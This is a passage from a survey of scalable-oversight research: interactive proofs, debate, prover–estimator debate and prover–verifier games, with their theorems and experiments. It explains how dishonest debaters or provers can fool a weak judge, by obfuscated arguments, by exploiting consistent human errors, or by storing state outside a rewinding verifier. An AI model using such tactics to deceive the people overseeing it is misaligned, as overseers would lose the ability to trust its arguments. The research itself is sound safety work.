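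They fix this by changing the verifier's loss. In a neural interactive proof, the loss is the verifier's worst error probability on any true input plus its worst on any false one. In the three-input case, minimising this loss leads the verifier to the valid protocol. They prove that if a problem has any valid proof system, the valid systems are exactly the approximate Stackelberg equilibria of this game. The loss is hard to train on, because a sample of inputs may not include the worst ones. They suggest adding another player that searches for inputs on which the verifier fails, but acknowledge that such a player won't always be available.

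### Human judgment as a black box

Every judge discussed so far has been an algorithm with a known definition. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers a model that drafts a legal contract. Every passage matters, because misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Whether a passage is right depends on how people would interpret it, and nobody has a formula for that interpretation.

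Some theoretical work on debate treats human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers a question "yes" or "no" in one step. Both the debaters and the verifier can consult it. A debater does this by predicting, from its training, what a person would say. When the verifier consults the oracle, a person actually answers, so only the verifier's queries count as human work. An oracle can also stand for a database, a web search or a laboratory test.

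A proof protocol relativizes if it still works when the computation being checked may consult any oracle. Shamir's result does not relativize, and the sum of $x+y+xy$ shows why. The original claim was only about 0 and 1, but the verifier was able to set $x$ to 417 because it had a formula. If 0 and 1 had instead stood for two clauses of a contract, and the claim had been about an expert's opinion of them, the verifier could not have done this, because 417 would not have stood for any clause.

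The PSPACE result for debate relativizes, meaning it still holds when the computation can query an oracle. The debaters repeatedly halve the disputed computation, and nobody has to look inside any step until only one is left. The judge can then consult the oracle about that step. When the computation contains a black box, a second prover does add power over a single prover.

Chen and colleagues quote the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team as saying that interactive-proof results must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. This requirement seems too strong for problems such as finding a greatest common divisor, where self-proving models do well without relativization. But someone can write an exact check for those problems, and oversight is hardest for problems where nobody can write one.

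### Debate with a constant number of human answers

The 2018 theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computing power, so an honest debater may need exponentially many steps to tell the truth. In doubly-efficient debate, both the honest debater and the verifier must be efficient. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest debater can win with little more work than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The protocol is simple if people always give the same answer to the same question.

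1. The first debater carries out the computation and writes down every step, including its prediction of each human answer.
2. The second debater points to a step that it says is wrong.
3. The verifier checks only that step, putting at most one question to a person.

The human does the same amount of work whether the computation has a thousand steps or a billion. The protocol relies on cross-examination, which lets the verifier read selected parts of the record and the players question separate copies of each debater. Barnes and Christiano had earlier shown that cross-examination raises the power of the original debate game to NEXP, the class listed in the table for two cooperating provers.

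People don't always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the protocol to uncertain answers. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The first debater leaves out one study and predicts that 75% of raters would find a clear flaw in its methods. If the second debater objects, human raters judge the study, and the first debater wins if the share who find such a flaw is close enough to 75%.

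Small errors in many such predictions could add up to a wrong conclusion, so the theorem depends on a number $K$ that measures how sensitive the conclusion is to them. If the probabilities of the human answers all shift by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than $K$ points. The verifier then needs a number of human answers proportional to $K^2$, however long the computation is.

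The number of answers the verifier needs can be constant and still be very large. In the published protocol, the verifier collects $192d^2\log 100$ answers about the disputed step, where $d$ is $150K$ rounded up. Even for $K=1$, this is about 20 million. The proof isn't optimized to keep the number low, but the verifier would need hundreds of thousands of answers in any case, because it has to detect errors of 1/600 in a probability.

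Some conclusions are also too sensitive to small changes in raters' judgments for the theorem to help. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if all of its 10,000 clauses are, and raters are almost certain to approve each one. If the chance of approval falls by 0.01 percentage points for every clause, the chance that all of them pass falls by about 63 points. $K$ is then close to 10,000 and $K^2$ close to 100 million, so having a person read every clause would take less work. The contract that motivates the work therefore fits the simple protocol but gains nothing from the one for uncertain answers. In general, Brown-Cohen and colleagues state, that protocol saves work only if $K$ grows more slowly than the square root of the number of steps.

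Both protocols also need an argument made of steps that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later account by the same researchers, partly defends this assumption. Human thought and a model's processing are both computations, so under a standard hypothesis, translating the model's reasoning into steps that people can judge makes it at most polynomially longer. That may still be far too long, since 10,000 steps would become a trillion if the length were cubed. Breaking the argument down only where the debaters disagree would avoid writing it all out, but this leads to the problem of obfuscated arguments, which a later design, prover–estimator debate, is meant to address.

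### One prover and 10,000 judgments

All of these debates need an honest opponent. Chen and colleagues ask whether a single prover would be enough when the computation consults an oracle. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that, in general, it isn't. If the conclusion depends on every one of many unpredictable oracle answers, a verifier without an opponent has to check them all.

The number of checks needed depends on how many answers must be false for the conclusion to be false. Suppose a model predicts, for each of 10,000 company records, whether an expert would say that it shows a breach of the law, and then draws a conclusion from its predictions. Suppose also that the conclusion can be false only if at least 1% of the predictions are false. If the conclusion is false, each random check has at least a 1% chance of finding a false prediction. The probability that the verifier exposes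 the false conclusion with 300 checks is then at least $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%.

If the conclusion is instead that no record shows a breach, one false prediction can hide the only breach, and 300 random checks would find it only 3% of the time. An honest opponent who knows which prediction is false can lead the verifier to it by repeatedly halving the list. This takes 14 rounds, because $2^{14}$ is 16,384, which exceeds the number of records. The expert then has to judge only one record. Unlike random checks, debate depends on having such an opponent. If the opponent doesn't know which prediction is false, the debate can end at a correct one, and the verifier will accept the false conclusion.

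Chen and colleagues build their main protocols for conclusions of the first kind, which they call robust. A computation is $\varepsilon$-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers change. Besides having its answers checked at random, the prover must prove that its list of questions and answers leads to the stated conclusion, because it could also lie about which questions the computation asks or what follows from the answers. Later questions may depend on earlier answers, so a dishonest prover could use slightly different lists at different stages. To prevent this, the prover first sends checksums, short summaries that tie it to one list. The number of oracle queries grows with $1/\varepsilon$ and with the number of layers of dependent questions. A cryptographic version removes the dependence on layers, but it is secure only against provers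 with limited computing power.

They argue that robustness is a natural requirement because people make mistakes, and a conclusion that a few mistakes could overturn is unreliable. This is convincing for averages and majority verdicts, but less so for the many safety claims that a single exception would make false, such as the claim that a program contains no back door.

They also suggest making a task robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against random slips, but not against a prover that concentrates its false predictions on one record. If three experts judge each of the 10,000 records, there are 30,000 answers to predict, and two false predictions about the same record are enough to hide a breach. The prover then has to falsify only 1 in 15,000 answers instead of 1 in 10,000, so random checks are less likely to expose it.

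Random mistakes also hurt honest provers, as in the conference-schedule example, but these proofs treat the oracle as a fixed function that makes no random mistakes. If the expert has a 1% chance of making a mistake on each of the 300 predictions, and the verifier rejects after any mismatch, an honest prover will pass only about 5% of the time. The verifier could tolerate a few mismatches, but would then need more checks to distinguish an honest prover from one that falsifies 1% of its predictions.

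Chen and colleagues also solve the case where the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, a formula with only small powers of its variables. The verifier can then ask about in-between values, like $x=417$ in the earlier example, and needs only one oracle query. Any database can be extended to such a polynomial, but computing one in-between value generally means combining every entry, so somebody the verifier trusts has to do that work. Nobody has such an extension for human judgment. Chen and colleagues describe the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple model could learn.

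### Rewinding the prover

The checksums are there to stop the prover from adapting its answers to the questions. Guan and colleagues published a simpler way to do this in October 2026. Because the prover is software, the verifier can save the prover's state, ask a question, restore the state and ask another. The prover then can't adjust one answer to fit another, as with the saved copies of debaters that Barnes described.

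A rewindable interactive proof works for robust computations and needs neither an honest opponent nor cryptography. After the verifier reads the description of the computation once, its running time depends mainly on the lengths of the input and output and on $1/\varepsilon$. Its chance of accepting an incorrect output is at most 1/3, even if the prover has unlimited computing power.

The guarantee fails if the prover can store anything outside the state that the verifier restores. A model that can write to a shared file or message another system might use either to record earlier questions. The verifier therefore has to isolate the prover completely, which may be difficult if the model uses tools.

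Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with a six-pixel judge like the one in the MNIST debate experiment. Each computation queried this judge between 256 and about 67 million times. The verifier queried it a median of about 76 times, with the chance of accepting a false result set at about one in a trillion. The protocol saved the verifier time only when the computation made more than about seven million queries. At the largest size, verification took an eighth as long as running the computation directly.

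Seventy-six random checks can't give an error rate of one in a trillion unless the computations are very robust. The chance of missing every false answer is that low only if about 30% of the answers are false. If false answers making up only 1% of the total could overturn a conclusion, the same error rate would require about 2,760 checks.

Signatures offer another way around the impossibility result. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, suppose that the oracle attaches a digital signature to every answer. The prover can't forge a signature, so the verifier can confirm that an answer is genuine without consulting the oracle again. This works for any computation, robust or not. It suits a database or laboratory that can sign its results automatically. If the oracle is a person, however, that person has to give and sign every answer, so the prover can no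 longer use predicted answers instead.

For the 10,000 records, the methods compare as follows, if experts always give the same answer.

| Method | What it relies on | Judgments an expert has to make |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every record | Nothing else | 10,000 |
| Debate | An honest opponent that can find a false prediction | 1 |
| One prover with random checks | A conclusion that is wrong only if at least 1% of predictions are false | About 300, for a 95% chance of exposing a false conclusion |
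| One prover with rewinding | The same, and a prover with no outside memory | A similar number |
| Signed answers | A trusted expert who signs every answer | 10,000 |

### Trained networks in place of ideal players

A soundness guarantee that holds against every prover also holds against neural networks. If the verifier is an algorithm that carries out each check exactly, as in self-proving models or the rewinding protocol, a trained prover can't fool it more often than the theorem allows. This guarantee applies to real systems, for computations that somebody has written out step by step in advance.

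Completeness requires a prover that follows the protocol, and none of these theorems shows that training will produce one. In debate, soundness also depends on training, because the verifier will accept a false claim if the opponent is a network that hasn't learned to find the false step. In a prover–verifier game, the verifier is itself a network, so its check is not exact.

Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that language models don't meet the assumptions of their theorem. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and don't expect practical learning algorithms to reach all of PSPACE. Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating their methods as a guarantee of safety. They call for a theory of how learning agents' data and computing power affect what a weak agent can verify. Complexity classes can't supply this theory because they describe how the work grows as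 problems get larger. A problem can be in P and still be too hard for a particular network.

The oracle is idealised too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the debaters can predict human judgments very accurately, and admit that this assumption may be too strong. They also leave open what happens when the oracle is consistently wrong on some set of questions, as it would be if the human judge never checked units.

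## Obfuscated arguments

Debate protects a weak judge only if the honest debater can find the false step in its opponent's argument. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could often prevent this.

The researchers had people debate physics problems before judges who knew less physics. To qualify, a judge had to answer five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. Dishonest debaters could dodge questions, or make ambiguous statements and settle on a meaning later. The researchers therefore made both sides state definite claims and allowed cross-examination. A person can't be copied partway through a debate, so one solution was to question a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the original statement.

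These changes didn't stop one tactic. In one problem, the dishonest debater had to defend the answer "It speeds up". The argument split into two questions, where "yes" to both would imply this answer, and each question split further in the same way. At every early split, either half could have contained the mistake, and the researchers saw no easy way to find it except by checking every part. As far as they could tell, they could build such an argument for every physics problem they had been studying.

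Irving and others had warned years earlier that honest play might take too much computation. The 2020 debates suggested that people can create this problem in ordinary language, with arguments that look honest. The evidence is informal, though, because the team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the arguments.

### An error that neither side can find

A debater can put an error into an argument without knowing where it is. Barnes and Christiano show this with formal logic, and a coin in a sealed box can stand for the unknown fact in their example. Suppose a debater has to defend the false claim that a train speeds up. The debater claims that the coin shows heads, and that if the coin shows heads, the train speeds up. In formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if the coin shows heads,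 only the second claim is false, and if it shows tails, only the first is. Nobody can tell which claim is false without opening the box.

With more sealed coins, the debater can split each claim in two again, which makes four claims, still with exactly one false. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims.

A debater's claims have to sound relevant, because a judge would notice if they had nothing to do with the question. In Barnes and Christiano's recipe, the debater chooses a subclaim that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it supports the answer, then defends both points in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has assumed so many false things that the wrong answer is easy to support.

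The honest debater can know that the answer is wrong and still be unable to find the error. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. If 91 were prime, $2^{90}$ would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 91. It leaves 64, so 91 isn't prime, but the test doesn't give its factors, 7 and 13.

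A dishonest debater who says that RSA-2048 is prime can pick a number $X$ and claim that there is no factor below $X$ and none above it. At least one of these claims is false. But an honest debater who could reliably identify a false claim at this split and every later one could factor the number, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that.

The dishonest debater can also make the same complaint about the honest side's proof that its test for primes works, saying that some step must be wrong though it can't tell which. In this example, the judge might still side with the honest debater, because proving that the test works is much easier than factoring a huge number. The judge had no such clue in the physics arguments. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest arguments as examples, and each had about 30 parts while still less than half complete. They thought the judge often had to be at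 least 99% sure of a single part to favour the honest side on it, which was probably unreasonable.

### One false step in a thousand

Some arguments fail if any step is false. If such an argument has 1,000 steps and exactly one is false, a judge who checks one step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. Checking 100 different steps raises the chance to 10%, and reaching 95% requires checking 950, at which point it would be simpler to read the whole argument.

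A long argument can easily be wrong even if each step looks convincing. If an argument has 1,000 steps, each 99.9% credible, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all the steps are true is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If the doubts aren't independent, the chance can be much lower or much higher. In the argument with 1,024 claims, each claim is about 99.9% credible, but the chance that they are all true is zero. If the only doubt about a proof is whether its author understood the subject, the steps may be either all true or all false, and the whole proof can be 99.9% credible too.

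A judge could face either of two debates about an argument of this length. In the first, the argument is sound and a dishonest critic says that it contains an error somewhere. In the second, the argument has one false step and an honest critic says the same thing. Both critics admit that they don't know where the error is, and the other side replies that each step is very likely to be true. If the judge considers the two cases equally likely at first, then checks 100 random steps and finds them all correct, the probability that the argument is flawed falls only from 50% to about 47%.

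If the judge requires the critic to name a false step, the honest critic has to guess and will nearly always pick a true step and lose, so the protocol is not sound. The judge could instead side with any critic who says there is an error somewhere, but then a dishonest critic can defeat every long, correct argument, and the protocol is not complete.

The side with the sound argument could still win by showing that the critic would have found any error. A physicist may be right to believe this, but the belief may rest on an intuition for tidy solutions, developed by solving hundreds of problems, that a judge can't check. When a reader suggested a debate about whether an argument is suspicious, the researchers agreed that this was the obvious next step but expected it to face the same difficulty.

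Another reader suggested making both sides write out their whole argument in advance. This works if the argument is short enough to write down, but it reduces what debate can verify. Barnes and Christiano conclude that efficient debaters can establish only conclusions in the complexity class MA, whereas the original hope was PSPACE. A judge can trust an argument that is small enough to search, or one that would still hold if a few of its steps were false. Barnes and Christiano believe that for many important decisions, neither kind of argument exists.

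*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a way to expose a bluffing debater. In the factoring example, the critic multiplies two primes and asks a fresh copy of the other debater whether the product has a factor in a certain range. The critic knows the answer, so it can catch the copy in a lie. But the copy can admit that it doesn't know. The judge would then need a reason to believe that the new problem is about as hard as the original, and the researchers couldn't find a useful way to state that condition. For some cryptographic puzzles, even generating a puzzle together with its solution is hard.

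### Prover–estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol, first published in 2025, in which the critic no longer has to find the error. The paper calls the critic the estimator because it only assigns probabilities. The prover makes the argument and also chooses which part of it to examine further, a choice the critic made in earlier forms of debate.

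1. The prover answers "yes" or "no" to the question, and the estimator gives a probability that "yes" is right.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too low, too high or about right. It then breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how the truth of one depends on the truth of another.
4. The protocol uses these probabilities to draw a random set of true and false subclaims, and works out whether the main claim would hold. This tests whether the new estimates are consistent with the old one.
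5. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the main claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.
6. At the bottom level, a person judges the remaining claim. The protocol compares this verdict with the estimator's probability, after the prover has again said whether that is too low or too high.

At each comparison, let $p$ be the estimator's earlier probability and $o$ the outcome, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. The prover's reward is

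$$\rho^{-k}\, s\,(o-p)$$

where $s$ is 1 if the prover said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 if it said "about right". The level $k$ counts down to 0 at the human verdict, so the stakes rise by a factor of $\rho$ at each level. There is also a starting reward of $\rho^{-(d+1)}$, where $d$ is the number of times the argument splits. The prover gets it if a random draw from the estimator's first probability agrees with the prover's answer. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

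For example, suppose that a claim holds only if all four of its subclaims do, that a person can judge each subclaim, and that $\rho$ is 4. The starting reward is then 1/16, and the stakes are 1/4 for the first comparison and 1 for the human verdict.

First, suppose the claim is false because one of its four subclaims is false, and neither model can identify which one. The estimator has information from elsewhere that the claim is false, so it gives the claim 0%. It treats each subclaim as equally likely to be the single false one, so it gives each a 75% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent, so a prover that defends the claim earns nothing before the human verdict. If the prover then challenges 75% as too low for some subclaim, it gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 the fourth time, for an average of zero.

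Now suppose that the claim and all four subclaims are true, and that the prover knows this. If the estimator lies and gives the same probabilities as before, the prover says that 75% is too low and gains 0.25 every time.

| Case | Estimate for the claim | Estimate for each subclaim | Prover's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim, location of the error unknown | 0% | 75% | 0 |
| True claim, honest estimator | 100% | 100% | 1/16 |
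| True claim, lying estimator | 0% | 75% | 1/4 |

The estimator therefore does better by reporting that a true claim is true. With the 75% estimates, it loses nothing against a prover that can't find the error, but it loses a quarter of a point against one that knows all four answers. To earn more than the starting reward, the prover has to know something specific that the estimator has got wrong, not just that an opponent can't find the error.

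In code review, the estimator could give low probabilities to the parts of a large, confusing program that the prover hasn't supported, without having to find a bug. The prover would have to supply tests that make the whole program credible.

### Stability and its price

The number $\rho$ measures how sensitive an argument is to errors in its subclaims. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$.

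Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a review that asks whether most studies show that a drug works. If two-thirds do, flaws would have to affect a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, to overturn the majority. In the worst case, that many favourable studies are always flawed. Each favourable study then has only a 25% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certain to be wrong, so $\rho$ is 4.

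An argument that needs all of its $q$ subclaims to be true has $\rho=q$, because a single error makes the argument fail. Arguments of this kind caused trouble in 2020. If an argument with 1,024 steps splits in two ten times, $\rho$ is 2 and the honest prover's starting reward is $1/2^{11}$, or 1/2,048, of the final stake. That is no better than having a critic pick steps at random.

The protocol does much better when an argument has more evidence than it needs. Suppose an argument has three levels, each claim holds if most of its nine subclaims do, and every subclaim is true. The bottom level has 729 claims, so a random critic would have a 1 in 729 chance of reaching any particular one. A claim fails only if at least five of its nine subclaims fail, so $\rho$ is 9/5, or 1.8. The starting reward is then about a tenth of the final stake.

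Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that if the prover has a stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim in it, it can earn at least the starting reward on average, whatever the estimator does. Soundness means that for every prover, there is an estimator of comparable ability that limits the prover's average reward to the starting reward multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small error. So if the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator responds as well as it can, the prover does best by answering nearly every question correctly.

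Soundness doesn't depend on stability, so the protocol doesn't reward false claims even when the prover's argument is unstable. It may reject true claims, though, because the estimator can win against an unstable argument even when the conclusion is true. Li and colleagues' rules against overly sensitive arguments have a similar drawback.

The estimator can be much larger than the phrase "comparable ability" suggests. The bound on its size includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about 134 million for nine. Arguments with many overlapping pieces of evidence at each level benefit most from stability, but the guarantee requires a far larger estimator for them.

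The proof also doesn't show how to train the estimator. It constructs one by gradually correcting its probabilities wherever the prover could distinguish them from the truth, but each correction requires the true answers, which nobody has. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure can't be run. The proof establishes that a suitable estimator exists and gives an upper bound on how large it has to be.

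The first version of the main theorem mistakenly defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the others. Three of the six researchers found the error and corrected the definition to use the probability of each subclaim by itself. The published objections and the one training experiment concern the earlier version.

### Objections and replies

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) summarised the protocol on the Alignment Forum in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. In response, Barnes praised the technical work but said that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of how serious obfuscated arguments are. In her view, the protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020. Honest arguments about physics can also depend on every one of their parts, so the protocol would reject them along with the dishonest ones.

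Jacob Pfau, a colleague of Irving's, replied that many people who knew about the problem should change their minds, because the result shows that obfuscation threatens only completeness. Barnes answered that she had always seen it that way, since a judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The challenge in 2020, she said, was to distinguish honest arguments from obfuscated ones.

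Barnes seems right on this point. The new protocol still improves on ignoring all such arguments, because it accepts long arguments that have enough evidence to spare, without anyone having to read them in full. Its value depends on how often such arguments exist, and Brown-Cohen and Irving say they haven't settled that.

Barnes saw two ways things might turn out well. First, the problem might rarely arise in practice. She thought it plausible that her recipe doesn't work for every claim, and that the honest debaters in 2020 could have won by relying more on independent lines of evidence. But she also thought counterexamples were easy to find. For instance, a model might learn to translate a language from text in that language alone and have no short argument for why a translation is right. Second, there might be a protocol that can determine whether the debaters would find an error if there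 were one. Such a protocol would accept the proof that the primality test works, because people who understand the mathematics can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma is true.

Brown-Cohen and Irving show that a stable argument exists whenever there are enough independent pieces of evidence. Somebody then has to judge whether the pieces are independent. For example, three newspaper reports that all repeat the same press release are only one piece of evidence.

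Pfau proposed a test for cases where it isn't clear what independent evidence would look like. The debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem but the judge doesn't, and they debate whether the proof uses some other theorem. The dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest debater has to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally choose.

Another commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes the two have the same knowledge, as they might if they were copies of one model and the estimator could see the prover's reasoning. If the prover is stronger or very different, the guarantee fails. Equal knowledge is a demanding condition, because a prover that can hide what it knows can pick a subclaim that it knows is true but the estimator doubts.

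Charlie Steiner raised the problem of consistent human error. Suppose people tend to reject negatively worded claims. The prover can word its subclaims to exploit this. If the estimator gives the true probability, it loses when the person disagrees. If it predicts the person's mistake, its estimates may contradict each other, and it loses at an earlier comparison. Irving agreed that this was a big issue. A person who checked every step would still make these errors, so a better way of choosing which steps to check can't remove them.

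### A test with trained models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used a version of the protocol to train language models to answer multiple-choice questions about long passages. Both roles started from the same small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The prover broke down a claim that a given answer was correct, and the debate continued until it reached a subclaim simple enough to check. Much stronger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge, and a majority vote over several checks decided each subclaim.

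They updated the estimator at every step and the prover at every fifth step, so that the estimator could respond to each new version of the prover, as the theory recommends. They departed from the theory in the estimator's loss, which was the squared difference between its probability and the judge's verdict. In the original game, the estimator loses what the prover gains.

Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. By a standard measure, training also barely changed the prover's outputs. In a sample debate from a 3-billion-parameter version, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, although it had access to the passage. An estimator can guarantee a squared error of 0.25 without reading anything by always giving 50%.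 Training an 8-billion-parameter version for 120 steps took four days and didn't solve the problem.

Guan and Hou attribute these failures to a mismatch between incentives and optimisation. A game may reward honesty at equilibrium, but gradient-based training can fail to reach that equilibrium. Each failure also made the others worse. The judge struggled to check incoherent subclaims, and its unreliable verdicts gave the estimator poor feedback. Because the estimator hadn't learned anything, the prover had no clear pattern to exploit.

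The general point is sound, and it applies to prover–verifier games too. But the experiment is weak evidence for the stronger claim that the failure is structural and would persist at larger scale. Guan and Hou list small models and limited computing power among the experiment's limitations. They also write in their abstract that the agents learned either to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or to convey no information, but the prover hardly changed, so it can't have learned much about exploiting those weaknesses.

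The experiment also didn't test obfuscation. The debates were shallow, and Guan and Hou had neither a set of arguments with hidden flaws nor a measure of how well the estimator handled them. They recommend first training the estimator on clear subclaims with reliable answers until its probabilities are accurate, and testing it on hidden flaws only after training is stable.

### The same argument before a trained verifier

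In a prover–verifier game, no critic has to find the error, because the training labels already show which answers are wrong. Kirchner and colleagues did not test obfuscated arguments, so how their game would handle them can only be inferred from its rules.

Suppose the sneaky prover learns to write 1,000-step arguments with one false step that neither it nor the verifier can find. The label still marks the answer as wrong, so training pushes the verifier to give lower scores to similar arguments, perhaps because they are long, depend on every step, or contain steps that the verifier can't check. The verifier can therefore become harder to fool without anyone finding an error.

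The verifier now also gives lower scores to the helpful prover's long arguments, even if they are sound. Because the helpful prover's reward depends on those scores, it learns to write solutions that are shorter or easier to check. The designer wants this when such a solution exists, but if every correct solution is long and delicate, the verifier will reject correct answers. The game then gives up completeness to protect soundness, much as prover–estimator debate does.

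The verifier learns caution from examples, so the sneaky prover can try to get around it by copying the form of the helpful prover's arguments. If it succeeds completely, the verifier must give a sound argument and an obfuscated one the same score. The main term of its loss on that pair is then $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69, and further training on such pairs cannot lower the average.

The 2024 experiment couldn't have shown any of this, because its sneaky solutions contained errors that a reader could find. GPT-4's ratings for the worst stretch of each solution stayed low, and Kirchner and colleagues take this to mean that GPT-4 could detect the flaw. Grade-school solutions are also short enough for a patient reader to check every step.

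The sneaky prover was also instructed to insert its errors, so it presumably knew where they were, whereas even the debater making an obfuscated argument can't find the flaw. The 2024 game thus trained the verifier against a prover that hid what it knew, a situation that the theory of prover–estimator debate rules out by assumption. It didn't include flaws that neither side can find, which prover–estimator debate was designed to handle.

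### Labels from easier problems

Labels are an advantage here because they can show that an argument is wrong even when nobody can say why. On the hardest problems, though, the verifier would have to rely on what it had learned from easier ones.

This could work where sound and obfuscated arguments differ visibly. In the factoring example, a trainer can multiply two large primes and know that the product isn't prime, which gives an unlimited supply of labelled problems as hard as the real ones. A verifier could soon learn to distrust arguments built from claims that one range after another contains no factor, and to accept a proof based on a primality test.

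If the two kinds of argument look the same, the verifier can learn from labels only how often arguments of that form are wrong. Suppose 30% of long arguments about textbook physics problems are wrong. The verifier learns to give such arguments a 70% chance of being right. On research problems, a dishonest prover might use long arguments mainly when it has no better way to defend a false answer, and 90% of them might be wrong. The verifier could not tell from the text of an argument that the rate had changed.

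The verifier could also become too suspicious. Easy problems usually have short solutions, so a long argument for an easy problem is probably flawed. A verifier that learns to distrust long arguments will be hard to fool, but it will also reject them on hard problems, where a correct solution may need a long argument.

The physics problems from 2020 would suit an experiment on this, since the researchers knew the answers. A verifier could train on obfuscated and honest arguments about the easier problems and then judge arguments about the harder ones. Irving wrote in 2025 that he hoped for more datasets for studying obfuscated arguments, because most experiments since 2020 had been too small or too shallow to detect the problem.

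## What experiments show

Most experiments on debate compare it with consultancy using a fixed judge, so they don't show whether training the judge would have helped more. Hammond and Adam-Day compared the protocols more directly by training the verifier under each one, including debate.

### A trained verifier in every protocol

In their toy task, the verifier decides whether two graphs are isomorphic. A graph is a set of dots with lines between some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if moving one graph's dots around can turn it into the other. The dataset contained 10,000 random graphs with about ten dots each. The provers and verifiers were small networks trained by reinforcement learning. A network with fewer layers can tell fewer graphs apart, so the researchers could precisely limit what the verifier could do alone.

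With one prover and several rounds of messages (the neural interactive proof), verifiers learned to recognise nearly all the isomorphic pairs. Debate, the 2021 game and the version with two cooperating provers brought no improvement. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this mainly to the task, which a simple procedure solves: the verifier sends a random dot from one graph, and the prover replies with the matching dot in the other. Suppose one graph is a star, with three dots joined to a central one, and the other is four dots in a row. If the verifier sends the centre of the star, the prover can't find a match, because no dot in the row has three lines. The verifier can't use this procedure in the 2021 game because it sends no messages. With two provers, the procedure is possible but harder to learn. The result is therefore weak evidence about tasks without such a shortcut.

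The more realistic task used the Python programs with planted bugs. GPT-4o played the provers and GPT-4o-mini the verifiers. In each of eight rounds, the researchers collected conversations about programs, then fine-tuned the original models on all the conversations so far in which the verifier had guessed correctly. For comparison, they trained GPT-4o-mini to judge programs without a prover.

Every protocol did modestly better than the lone verifier. The neural interactive proof and its two-prover version improved the most, by around 11%. The researchers also ran each trained system ten times on every test program and counted the programs that the verifier got wrong all ten times. Most protocols had significantly fewer of these than the lone verifier, and the one with two cooperating provers had the fewest.

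Debate and the lone verifier both accepted too few programs, and training made this worse because only the verifier's correct guesses go into the training data. Suppose half of 100 programs are correct, and the verifier rightly accepts 15 and rightly rejects 45. It then learns from three times as many rejections as acceptances.

In a "stabilised" version of the training, Hammond and Adam-Day therefore replaced the verifier's guess with the true label in some of the conversations. Under every protocol, this reduced the number of programs that the verifier always got wrong, and debate did particularly well on that measure. Average accuracy changed little, rising under some protocols and falling under others, but the lone verifier's rose a lot, probably because its training was now closer to ordinary learning from labelled examples. Part of the original 11% may reflect a poorly trained baseline.

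In this experiment, adding an opponent improved average accuracy less than letting the verifier question a single prover. This ranking is fragile, though, because a change in the training recipe alone improved debate's worst-case results. Hammond and Adam-Day also tested only one form of debate, and their judge learned from labels, unlike the judge in the 2018 debate proposal.

Researchers who repeated the MNIST experiment in 2026 found another sign that training the overseer matters. Their judge saw four of an image's 36 squares, and the first player committed to an answer. When the judge was fixed, that answer was right about 5 to 23 percentage points more often in debate than in consultancy across six sets of images. A consultant could choose squares that misled the judge, but an opponent made this harder. When the judge kept training on the squares the players chose, and also knew which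 digit the first player claimed, accuracy on MNIST was about 94% in consultancy and no higher in debate. The opponent seems mainly to have made up for the fixed judge's inability to learn.

### Judges who cannot see the text

Trials of debate in ordinary language began with reading comprehension, using QuALITY, a collection of hard questions about long passages. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested one-turn and then two-turn debates, with people as debaters and judges. Neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy. They reported the results in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* and *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*.

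Michael and colleagues allowed longer exchanges and recruited better debaters. Their 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team. In each debate, the debaters had read a science fiction story that the judge had not. The stories averaged about 28,000 characters. On each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations verified by the software. The judge stated a probability for each of two answers after every round and decided when to end the debate.

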